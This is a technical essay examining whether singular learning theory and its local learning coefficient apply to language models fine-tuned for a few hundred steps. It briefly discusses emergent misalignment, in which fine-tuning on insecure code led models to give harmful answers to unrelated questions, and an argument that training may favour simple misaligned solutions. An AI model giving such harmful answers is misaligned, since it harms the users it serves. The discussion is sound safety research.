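# Does singular learning theory apply to briefly fine-tuned models?

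## The concepts from singular learning theory and fine-tuning

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about twenty years. Neural networks are models of this kind, and since about 2020 a small group of researchers, several of them at the University of Melbourne and the research organisation Timaeus, have applied the theory to deep learning. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, a number they estimate at the weights of a trained network and interpret as a measure of how complex the network's solution is.

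Fine-tuning is a short second round of training. Developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it on a much smaller dataset, for example so that it follows instructions or answers in a certain style. The central results of SLT concern minima of the loss, but a fine-tuning run usually stops before the weights reach one. Whether the local learning coefficient is still meaningful where the run stops depends on how the coefficient is defined.

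### Loss, posterior and singular models

A network with weights w assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to each output y given an input x. In a language model x is the text so far and y the next token. For n training examples the training loss is the average

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w),

and the population loss L(w) is the expectation of the same quantity over the whole data distribution. L_n is a noisy estimate of L. The geometry in SLT is the geometry of L, although in practice researchers only ever have L_n.

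Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single w. It combines a prior φ(w), the distribution before any data, with the n examples to give a posterior proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nL_n(w)). Because of the factor n, if two settings of the weights differ by 0.01 in average loss, their relative probability changes by a factor of e after 100 examples and by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ after 10,000. A tempered posterior has an extra factor β in the exponent, so the loss has a total weight b = nβ. A small b, or high temperature, gives more probability to weights with higher loss.

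The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the predictions change with the weights. Its entry (i, j) is the expected product of the derivatives of log p(y|x,w) with respect to w_i and w_j. If a small move in some direction leaves every prediction unchanged, the matrix is zero along that direction and has no inverse. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere; otherwise it is singular. Networks with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative input and pass positive input through) fail both conditions, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the matrix of a feedforward ReLU network has no inverse at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

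In a regular model, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best parameter as data accumulate, and the inverse of the Fisher matrix gives the Gaussian's shape. In a singular model, the Fisher matrix has no inverse, so this description fails, and the posterior can take quite different shapes in different regions of weight space.

### Counting nearly optimal weights

SLT replaces the bell with a volume. Let w* be a local minimum of L, draw a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. As ε goes to zero, Watanabe proved, this volume follows the law

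V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more of the surrounding weights are almost as good as w*.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight u and its loss is u². The loss is below ε when |u| < √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the loss is u⁴ instead, the interval is |u| < ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. Halving ε shrinks the first interval to 71% of its length and the second only to 84%. Specifying a weight inside the interval then takes an extra half a bit for u², a quarter of a bit for u⁴, and about λ bits in general.

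The loss u²v² has two weights. Restrict both to the range from −1 to 1 and write s = √ε, so that the condition is |uv| < s. In the quadrant where both weights are positive, every v qualifies as long as u is below s, which gives a strip of area s. For larger u, v has to stay below s/u, and that region has area s·log(1/s). The four quadrants together come to

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε·(−log ε).

The logarithmic term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The minima of this loss are the two axes, which form a cross. From the centre, moving along either u or v leaves the loss unchanged, but moving along both at once increases it. Near any other point on the cross, the loss is approximately a constant times a single square, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

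A count of curved directions would have gone wrong here. All second derivatives of u²v² vanish at the centre, and so does the second derivative of u⁴ at zero. As the tutorial post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* points out, such a count can assign zero effective dimensions to a loss that plainly is not constant. (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ.)

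For a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is a sum of d squares, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The steepness of the squares affects only the constant c, so 1000u² and 0.001u² both have λ = 1/2. If the sum has fewer squares than the model has weights, λ is half the number of squares. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview with Filan, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave the example of ten variables and eight squares. Two directions are free, so λ is 4, while a regular model with ten parameters would have λ = 5.

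More generally, suppose that in suitable coordinates the excess loss is a product of powers u₁^k₁·u₂^k₂·…, and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂·…. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/k_j, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. Setting every h to zero gives the three results above. A 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that such coordinates exist whenever the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. These coordinates can still be hard to find. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. A language model has billions of variables, so every λ reported for one is an estimate.

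### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it controls how much probability the posterior puts on a region. The local free energy of a neighbourhood B is minus the log of the posterior mass in it, before normalization:

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B φ(w)·exp(−nL_n(w)) dw.

Low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's formula, in its local form, is

F_n(B) = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

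With n examples, weights count in the integral only if their excess loss is at most about 1/n, because beyond that the exponential is tiny. The volume of those weights is V(1/n), or about c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives, roughly, the two terms in λ and m. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have long used to choose between models.

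The first term, which rewards fit, grows faster with the number of examples, n, than the second, which penalizes complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that minimum A has a loss 0.001 lower than minimum B, but λ is 60 at A and 50 at B. A then gains 0.001·n from its better fit and loses 10·log n to its greater complexity. At 10,000 examples, the gain is 10 and the loss is 92, so the posterior has far more mass around B, even though B fits worse. The two terms balance near 117,000 examples. At a million, the gain is 1,000 and the loss is 138, so the posterior favors A. Murfet and others call this kind of switch a phase transition.

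When two minima have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ has more posterior mass around it once the number of examples, n, is large. The Alignment Forum post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* works this out for the one-weight loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, which is zero at −1 and at 1. Near −1 the loss is approximately 16(w+1)², with λ = 1/2, and near 1 it is approximately 4(w−1)⁴, with λ = 1/4. To leading order, integrating around each minimum shows that the mass around 1 is about 2.9·n^(1/4) times the mass around −1, which is 29 times at 10,000 examples.

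λ also governs generalization, though in a restricted sense. If one averages the predictions of all weights under the posterior, and some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, the expected error on new data is λ/n to leading order. Murfet and colleagues stress that this does not carry over to a single best-fitting setting of the weights, whose error also falls as 1/n but with a different and generally larger constant. A deployed model is always a single setting.

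### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define a version for a single point in that space in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Their local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), is the volume exponent inside a closed ball around w*, a local minimum of the population loss. The definition assumes that no weights in the ball have a lower loss than w*. The paper also proves that the LLC stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, which is not guaranteed for older measures of flatness based on curvature.

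To estimate it they avoid volumes and use the posterior. Choose a checkpoint w*, form a tempered posterior, and add a quadratic penalty of strength γ that keeps it near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The estimate is then

λ̂(w*) = nβ·(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over this localized distribution. In words: let the weights wander around w* as far as the posterior allows, see by how much the loss rises on average, and multiply by b = nβ. A solution with many free directions lets the weights wander far at little cost, and the estimate comes out low.

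With the exact loss and no penalty, this recovers the exponent exactly for u² and u⁴. Under a density proportional to exp(−b·u²), the average of u² is 1/(2b), and multiplying by b gives 1/2. For u⁴, the average is 1/(4b) and the result is 1/4. For u²v², the multiplicity makes the estimate too low. Using the area computed above, it is about 1/2 − 1/(log b + 1.96). Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, so 10,000 examples give b ≈ 1,090 and an estimate of 0.39, and even a million examples give only 0.42. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) likewise puts the bias of the estimator at the order of 1/log(nβ). How to choose β and γ, and how λ̂ behaves at a point that is not a minimum, are separate topics.

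Nobody can compute the average E exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w* and repeats the update

Δw = (η/2)·(−b·∇L_batch(w) + γ(w* − w)) + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and L_batch the loss on a small random batch of examples. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the penalty pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. If the steps are small and the chain runs long enough to reach equilibrium, the weights it visits are approximately a sample from the localized posterior. One throws away the early steps, averages the loss over the rest and puts the average into the formula. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

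It is uncertain whether the chain reaches equilibrium in a large network, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee of convergence. The best test so far uses deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because Miki Aoyagi has worked out their true coefficients. Lau and colleagues matched those values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true values for language models are unknown, so estimates can't be checked against them. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values estimated for language models are most likely wrong, and that he has more trust in how the estimate changes during training.

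### What a fine-tuning run does

A fine-tuning run starts from the weights w₀ of a pretrained model, which come from a very long optimization on another loss. The developer supplies a new dataset, which defines a new loss. At each step, the optimizer computes the gradient of the new loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights a small distance against it. The learning rate, which scales that distance, is usually much smaller than the peak rate in pretraining. With 8,000 examples, batches of 32 and two passes over the data, the run takes 500 steps.

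A fine-tuning run ends when its schedule ends or when performance on held-out examples stops improving. Either can happen while the gradient of the new loss is still nonzero. Many schedules also lower the learning rate towards zero near the end, so the weights stop changing and the loss curve flattens even if there is no minimum nearby.

Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension (the rank) of 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

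A LoRA adapter is a singular model by construction. Multiplying B on the right by any invertible 16-by-16 matrix and A on the left by its inverse leaves their product unchanged, which gives up to 256 directions in which the weights can move without changing the model, whatever the data. The smallest possible adapter has one number in each factor, u and v. If the best adapter changes nothing, its squared-error loss is, up to a constant factor, u²v², the cross from the third small case. An LLC for the adapter's weights and an LLC for all the model's weights refer to different parameter spaces, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

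### Two separate questions

A claim from SLT about a fine-tuned model may assume that training behaves like Bayesian learning, or only that a number measured at the final checkpoint has the same meaning as in the theory. Evidence for one of these assumptions is not evidence for the other.

In Bayesian learning, the posterior shifts as more examples arrive, whereas in training an optimizer takes more steps. Murfet told Filan that the correspondence between the two is a testable prediction that currently has no rigorous justification. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) still call it a hypothesis but offer some support for it. They calculated which changes to the training data should shift the posterior between two algorithms for checking brackets, and ordinary training on the changed data did shift the proportion of networks that ended up with each. There is also some theory for noisy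 optimizers. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), SGLD drifts from less singular towards more singular parts of a set of minimizers. This result concerns SGLD after it has reached the minimizers, and the argument requires an analytic loss.

If these efforts fail, claims such as "fine-tuning will find the solution with the lower λ" lose their basis. LLC measurements would still be valid, because the researcher constructs the posterior that the estimator uses. For example, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) takes a checkpoint on the training path, places a Gaussian prior around it, and studies the resulting "local Bayesian model". The optimizer only supplies w*. For the loss u⁴, the LLC at u = 0 is 1/4 even if someone chooses that point by hand, without any training.

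Even perfectly Bayesian training would not be enough to make the measurement sound. A single exact draw from the posterior exp(−b·u²) typically lies about 1/√(2b) away from the minimum, where the slope is not zero. The measurement requires w* to be a local minimum of the loss, or close enough to one that the difference does not matter, and 500 steps of fine-tuning do not guarantee this.

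## The conditions the theory requires and the ones a short run breaks

Besides a local minimum, the free energy formula and the LLC require assumptions about the data, the model, the prior and the number of examples. A fine-tuned model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Lau and colleagues list most of them in the appendices to their paper and add that they are sufficient but not necessary, so the theory's conclusions may still hold for a model that fails one.

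### A constructed run

To check the conditions against a concrete case, suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on n = 6,000 question-answer pairs, in batches of 16, for one epoch (a single pass over the data), at a constant learning rate η = 10⁻⁵. The run takes 6,000/16 = 375 steps. The answers average 300 tokens, and only answer tokens count towards the loss. The developer may train all the weights or a LoRA adapter.

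These numbers are close to those of a well-known 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security holes. The models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, and Betley and colleagues trained their open-weight models on it for one epoch with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

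Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the same settings on several narrow datasets. In most cases misalignment kept growing as the training loss fell, so a model's behaviour depended on where its run stopped. In some cases the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. They also tried different learning-rate schedules and found no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower loss. They suggest that the runs may all have ended in one local minimum, or in different minima with the same problem, but similar scores can't show that any run reached a minimum.

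A run of 375 steps may be too short to reach a minimum of the loss. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η = 10⁻⁵, in a direction where the loss has second derivative h, each step removes a fraction ηh of the distance to the minimum. After 375 steps, a fraction of about exp(−0.00375·h) remains, which is 96% for h = 10 and 2% for h = 1,000. Most developers instead use Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about η per step, so 375 steps usually can't reach a minimum where any weight differs from its pretrained value by much more than 0.00375.

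### The list

| Condition | What depends on it | The constructed run |
|---|---|---|
| The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution | Free energy formula | Nearly meets it |
| The log-likelihood is analytic in the weights, and the best weights lie inside the allowed region | Existence of λ, free energy formula | Usually meets the first part; can break the second |
| Relatively finite variance (explained below) | Free energy formula | Unknown |
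| The prior is smooth and positive near w* | Free energy formula | Meets it, but the prior may be narrow |
| n is large | Free energy formula | Doubtful |
| No weights near w* have a lower loss | Definition of the LLC | Breaks it, as a rule |
| No equally good weights near w* are more degenerate | Local free energy formula | Unknown |
| The weights are a draw from the posterior | Predictions about what training finds | Breaks it, as far as anyone knows |

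The theory assumes independent samples, and supervised fine-tuning comes close to meeting that condition. If a language model wrote the 6,000 examples from twenty templates, many of them are near copies, and the effective n is smaller. Training for a single epoch helps because every batch is new to the model, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss at the current weights. This stops being true in a second pass. Reinforcement learning breaks the condition because the model generates its own training data, and the distribution shifts with the weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points to Bayesian statistics for dependent data as the work needed to cover such training.

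The tokens within an answer depend on one another, so the independent unit is the whole example, and its loss is the sum of about 300 token losses. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the loss over the tokens of each text, while n still counts texts. This makes exp(−nL_n) already a tempered posterior, with the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens. Losses below are per example unless marked as per token.

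The theory's requirement of analyticity rarely causes problems, since many current language models use smooth activation functions rather than ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. The requirement on where the minimum lies is harder to meet. Lau and colleagues assume that the allowed region of weight space is bounded and that some of the best weights lie in its interior. Suppose the right answer to a question is always the same and a single weight u gives it the probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), which keeps falling as u grows. At u = 10 it is 0.000045 and still falling. A dataset that teaches one fixed refusal is close to this case, and more training would not bring the run to a minimum because the loss has none. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, creates a minimum, but of a different loss.

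The condition of relatively finite variance concerns sampling noise. It requires, first, that all the best weights give the same predictions. Second, if r is the log of the ratio between the probability that the best weights give an example and the probability that weights w give it, the average of r must be at least some fixed positive multiple of the average of r². A coin example shows what can happen when the first part fails. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model allows only a probability of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, so that 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good. In 6,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about √6,000 ≈ 77, and each extra head favours 0.6 by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 nats (natural-log units). Chance alone therefore separates the two by about 31 nats, while log n is only 8.7. The condition holds automatically if some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly,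 but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one may assume it for real data. The length of the run doesn't affect the condition, which depends on the model and the data, not the optimizer.

### What happens to the LLC away from a minimum

The minimum condition is different, because λ loses its meaning without it. Suppose the loss has a slope of size g at the checkpoint w*, so that close up it looks like a tilted plane. In a small ball around w*, the weights with loss below L(w*) + ε fill half the ball and a thin slice beyond. As ε goes to zero, their volume approaches half the ball's volume, so the exponent of ε is 0. Wang and colleagues define the volume with an absolute value, |L(w) − L(w*)| < ε, and also require that no nearby weights have a lower loss. Without that requirement, the region is a slab about 2ε/g thick, and the exponent is 1 regardless of how many weights the model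 has or how many directions leave its predictions unchanged.

The theory still requires a local minimum, the only kind of point where Wang and Murfet define the LLC. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which applies the LLC estimator to language models, states the estimator's formula for a "parameter point" w* and does not require a minimum there. The formula gives a number for any weights, but where the loss has a nonzero gradient, that number does not estimate a volume exponent.

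Small errors in locating a minimum seem to matter less. Lau and colleagues tested deep linear networks and found the estimates as accurate at minima that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had reached on the training loss as at exact minima of L. The runs in that test had converged, so it gives no evidence about a run that stopped after 375 steps.

Even a converged run can fail the condition that no equally good weights nearby are more degenerate. For example, the loss u²v⁴ is zero on both axes. In a ball of radius 0.05 around (0, 0.1), it behaves like a constant times u², so λ = 1/2. A ball of radius 0.2 around the same point also contains part of the u-axis, where the loss behaves like v⁴, so λ = 1/4 for the whole ball. In a large network, nobody knows where the more degenerate points are.

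### What 6,000 examples leave out

A small n makes complexity matter more. Suppose solution A has a λ lower by 100 than solution B, and that everything in the free energy formula beyond the log n term cancels. The posterior then favours A unless B's training loss is lower by more than

100 · log(6,000)/6,000 ≈ 100 · 8.7/6,000 ≈ 0.145 nats per example,

or about 0.0005 nats per token. With a million examples the threshold would be 0.0014 nats per example, about a hundredth of that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this trade-off to argue that a posterior may prefer a simple misaligned solution to a complex aligned one that fits better, and they state the assumption that the lower-order terms cancel. Fine-tuning, with its small datasets, looks like the natural place to apply the argument.

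The multiplicity term is negligible because log log 6,000 is 2.2, so a difference of 10 in m changes the balance by 22 nats, compared with 870 from λ. The remainder that "stays bounded as n grows" is a bigger concern. The theorem doesn't limit how large that bound can be, and in a model with thousands of curved directions, their contributions to the remainder add up.

A single direction is enough to see this. Let the excess loss be hu²/2 and let the prior on u be a Gaussian around zero with standard deviation σ. The posterior mass before normalization comes out as 1/√(1 + nhσ²), so the direction adds

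½·log(1 + nhσ²)

to the free energy. For very large n this is ½·log n, as it should be with λ = 1/2, plus the constant ½·log(hσ²). That approximation needs nhσ² to be much larger than 1. With h = 1 and σ = 0.01, however, nhσ² is only 0.6 at 6,000 examples, and the direction costs 0.24 nats where ½·log n would give 4.35. A difference of 100 in λ corresponds to 200 such directions. They cost 47 nats in total instead of 870, and the threshold drops from 0.145 to about 0.008 nats per example.

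The value of σ is invented, but fine-tuning gives a reason to make it small. A broad Gaussian is a reasonable prior when training starts from random weights, because little is known about where the solution is. Starting from a pretrained model w₀ provides much more information. A consistent Bayesian would use the pretraining posterior as the prior for fine-tuning, and that distribution is narrow in every direction that mattered for pretraining. It can still be positive everywhere, so the condition on the prior holds and the formula is correct in the limit, but the formula needs much more data to become accurate.

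The extreme case is fine-tuning on more data from the pretraining distribution. If pretraining used a billion texts and fine-tuning adds 6,000, log n goes from log(1,000,000,000) to log(1,000,006,000). For a λ difference of 100, this changes the balance by 0.0006 nats. Real fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data, so the shift will be larger, but using λ·log(6,000) for a fine-tuned model means assuming that the weights held no information from pretraining.

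An informative prior also favours solutions close to the pretrained model. At a distance δ from w₀, the log density of the Gaussian prior is δ²/(2σ²) nats lower than at w₀. For σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the difference is 50 nats, slightly more than the 47 nats from the 200 extra directions, and it does not depend on n. In a short run, the starting point may therefore influence the outcome as much as λ does.

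Zhang and colleagues found some signs that the starting point matters. They recorded the models' internal activations on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. This is consistent with an informative prior, but any procedure that starts at w₀ and moves only a little would show the same dependence. Under Adam, each weight can move at most 0.00375, which keeps the model near w₀ but is not a prior. A prior loses influence when the same loss is measured on more examples, whereas this limit depends only on the learning rate and the number of steps.

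The threshold applies to the training loss, so sampling noise also matters. Suppose the difference between the log-probabilities that A and B assign to an example has a standard deviation of 5 nats. The average difference over 6,000 examples then has a standard error of 5/√6,000 ≈ 0.065 nats, almost half the 0.145-nat threshold. A second dataset of the same size could change which of the two has the higher posterior probability.

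Some people who work with SLT think its asymptotic formulas can fail even when learning is exactly Bayesian. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives the example of networks that learn modular addition with a squared-error loss. According to the post, mean field theory, a different approximation from physics, makes exact predictions for these networks, and experiments confirm them. If that is right, the formulas could fail even if SGD sampled exactly from the posterior.

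### Two meanings of "far from equilibrium"

People who say that a fine-tuned model is far from equilibrium sometimes mean that the gradient at the checkpoint is not zero. A researcher can estimate that gradient by averaging over many examples. At other times they mean that the distribution of final weights over repeated runs would still change if every run went on for longer. This distribution is a property of the training procedure and cannot be determined from a single checkpoint.

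Neither condition implies the other. On the loss u², SGD with a constant learning rate and constant noise settles into a fixed distribution, but almost every single run, like a single draw from the posterior, is at a point where the gradient is nonzero. On the earlier loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, every noiseless run started at −0.5 converges to −1, where the gradient is zero, although for large n the posterior puts most of its mass near the minimum at 1.

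In that second case the LLC at −1 is perfectly meaningful, but the prediction that training ends up where λ is lower is false.

The constructed run is probably far from equilibrium in both senses. Its gradient vanishes only if the pretrained model was already very close to a minimum of the new loss, or if the loss curves steeply in every direction the model still had to move in. If the developer repeats the run with the data in a different order, the results will cluster around w₀, because each repetition starts there and has only 375 steps. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) connects SGD with a tempered posterior, but for the late stage of long runs and for a local steady state "if it exists".

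### The objection and who holds it

A critic can object to inferring from a low LLC that a fine-tuned model has learned a simple solution. If the loss still has a slope at the checkpoint, the volume exponent does not measure degeneracy, so the estimate has no true value to approach. The free energy formula cannot supply one, because it applies near a minimum, and with 6,000 examples and a narrow prior the terms it omits may outweigh the λ term. Even a correct λ would not explain why training produced this model, because the posterior does not describe where training ends after 375 steps from w₀. On this view, the LLC estimate is the output of a sampling procedure that no theorem links to complexity.

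The parts of this argument come from different people, some of them friendly to the theory. *My criticism of singular learning theory* (Skalse, 2023) mainly disputes a different point, the inference from a low λ to good generalization. In the discussion below the post, a defender of SLT says that the theory comes close to explaining how models with very many parameters can generalize at all, but lists three open questions: whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice, how the posterior relates to SGD, and whether relatively finite variance holds in the cases of interest. Another participant thinks that realistic networks have enough data for measurements of SLT quantities, but that the difference between SGD and sampling from the posterior matters much more than many people realize. The calculation above gives reason to doubt that a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples is enough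 data for those measurements.

SLT researchers acknowledge that SGD differs from Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones under the posterior. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning and "not directly for stochastic gradient descent". Lau and colleagues say in a footnote that the LLC's role in favouring some solutions over others is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it carries over. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a case that supports this. When transformers learned linear regression from examples in their input, training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorizing one with a higher LLC. A posterior would shift in the same order as n grows. Those networks were trained from scratch, and it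 is an open question whether a few hundred steps from a pretrained model follow the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues' most relevant concession for fine-tuning is that the LLC estimator's justification presumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss. They know of no clear way to check this in practice, and it is unlikely to be true during training, when they usually estimate the LLC. They still use the estimates because they have been useful in a series of studies, and because there is some reason to believe that the order of the values is right even where the values themselves are wrong. Their experiments compared attention heads within one network over a single training run. Comparing a fine-tuned checkpoint with its pretrained model is more demanding, because the two may have very different slopes on the loss in question, and if the slope affects the estimates, it can reverse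 their order.

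## Whether SGD reaches a tempered posterior, and how long it takes

At a constant learning rate, the noise from random batches keeps SGD moving around a minimum, and over many steps the distribution of the weights can become stable. If that distribution were a tempered posterior, SLT could predict where training ends, with a b that depends on the learning rate and batch size. This b is separate from the one a researcher sets in the LLC estimator. For a fine-tuned model, the prediction would hold only if SGD's long-run distribution is a tempered posterior and the run lasts long enough to get close to it.

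### A quadratic minimum with constant noise

Take a single weight u with its minimum at zero and a loss of hu²/2, where h is the curvature. Let C be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, so that the average gradient of a batch of S examples has variance C/S. One step of SGD is then

u ← (1 − ηh)·u + noise of variance η²C/S.

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second scatters it. If the developer repeats the run many times, the variance V of u across the runs changes at each step to (1 − ηh)²V + η²C/S. For small ηh it stops changing at

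V = ηC/(2hS).

In continuous time this is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a spring that pulls the walker back. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, work out the case of many weights and show that the long-run distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior exp(−b·hu²/2) is also a Gaussian centred there, with variance 1/(bh). The two coincide when

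b = 2S/(ηC).

Raising the learning rate therefore raises the temperature, and using a larger batch lowers it. If some weights reproduce the data distribution exactly, C and h both equal the Fisher information at the minimum. The constructed run has η = 10⁻⁵ and S = 16, so in a direction with h = C = 100 the formula gives b = 32,000. That is about five times the number of examples, so the long-run distribution would be narrower than the ordinary posterior.

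For this result, Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small enough for a continuous approximation, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. A singular model violates the last assumption. In a direction with h = 0 there is no restoring force, so the variance grows by η²C/S at every step and never settles.

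Mandt and colleagues also divide a run into three phases. SGD first searches for the neighbourhood of a minimum, then moves fairly directly towards that minimum, and samples from the long-run distribution only in the last phase. They say their assumptions often fail in the search phase, and that they can say little in general about what SGD does there.

### How far 375 steps go

The average run approaches the minimum as plain gradient descent does, so after 375 steps a fraction exp(−0.00375·h) of the initial displacement remains. The variance converges twice as fast, reaching a fraction 1 − exp(−2ηht) of its final value after t steps. With h = 100, 69% of the displacement remains after 375 steps and the variance has reached 53% of its final value. With h = 1, the figures are 99.6% and less than 1%.

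The remaining displacement from the minimum matters more than the variance. Suppose the pretrained weight starts 0.01 from the minimum and h = C = 100. The long-run standard deviation is about 0.00056, but after 375 steps the average displacement is still 0.0069, more than twelve standard deviations. Under the tempered posterior with b = 32,000, the log density at that distance is 75 nats below its peak. SGD would need about 2,900 steps to reduce the average displacement to one standard deviation.

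Adam changes these figures because it divides each weight's gradient by a running root-mean-square of its recent values. When batch noise dominates the gradient, the divisor is about √(C/S), so the effective learning rate is η·√(S/C). With C = h, the exponent after 375 steps becomes 0.015·√h instead of 0.00375·h. Adam is then faster than plain SGD where the curvature h is below 16 and slower above that.

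| Curvature h | SGD: displacement left | SGD: share of final variance | SGD: steps to 95% of final variance | Adam: displacement left | Adam: share of final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.7% | 150,000 | 98.5% | 3% |
| 100 | 69% | 53% | 1,500 | 86% | 26% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 100% | 15 | 22% | 95% |

The Adam columns are rough because they assume a direction that lies along a single weight and ignore momentum. They also describe progress towards a distribution other than a tempered posterior. The final variance under Adam is η/(2√(Sh)), which is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, whereas a tempered posterior's variance is inversely proportional to the curvature itself. Mandt and colleagues treat this kind of gradient rescaling as one of the settings that determine the long-run distribution, along with the learning rate and the batch size.

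More passes over the data would help in the steep directions. At 375 steps per epoch, plain SGD needs four epochs to reach 95% of the final variance in directions with h = 100, and 400 epochs in those with h = 1. Mandt and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, a stochastic-gradient sampler can produce at most one effectively independent draw per pass through the data. The constructed run makes only one pass, and it is still moving toward the stationary distribution during that pass.

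### What SGD's noise does to the long-run distribution

The match with a tempered posterior requires noise that is equally strong in all directions, which the relation C = h rules out. Under that relation, the long-run variance is η/(2S), which does not depend on h. Plain SGD then scatters equally far in steep and flat directions, while a posterior extends further along the flat ones. Matching the posterior would require b to be 32,000 in a direction with h = 100 and 3.2 million in a direction with h = 1, so no single temperature describes both. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate and gradient rescaling that bring the two distributions as close as possible, and they present the method as approximate.

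If the noise and the curvature have different principal axes, the long-run distribution also contains currents. The weights keep circulating around the minimum in a preferred direction, which an equilibrium distribution does not allow. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) credits Chaudhari and Soatto (2018), among others, with the finding that uneven noise and degenerate minima can produce such currents. In the quadratic model, the circulation takes about as long as the relaxation, so a run of 375 steps is too short to complete a loop except in very steep directions. The currents therefore count against SGD as a sampler in long runs but hardly affect a short one.

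Symmetries cause a sharper mismatch. Take the smallest LoRA adapter, which has two numbers, u and v, that affect the model only through their product. Let G be the gradient of a batch's loss with respect to uv. One step of SGD with learning rate η changes u by −ηGv and v by −ηGu. When we square the new values and subtract, the cross terms cancel, so the step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²G². Gradient noise therefore always shrinks this difference, and in the long run |u| = |v|.

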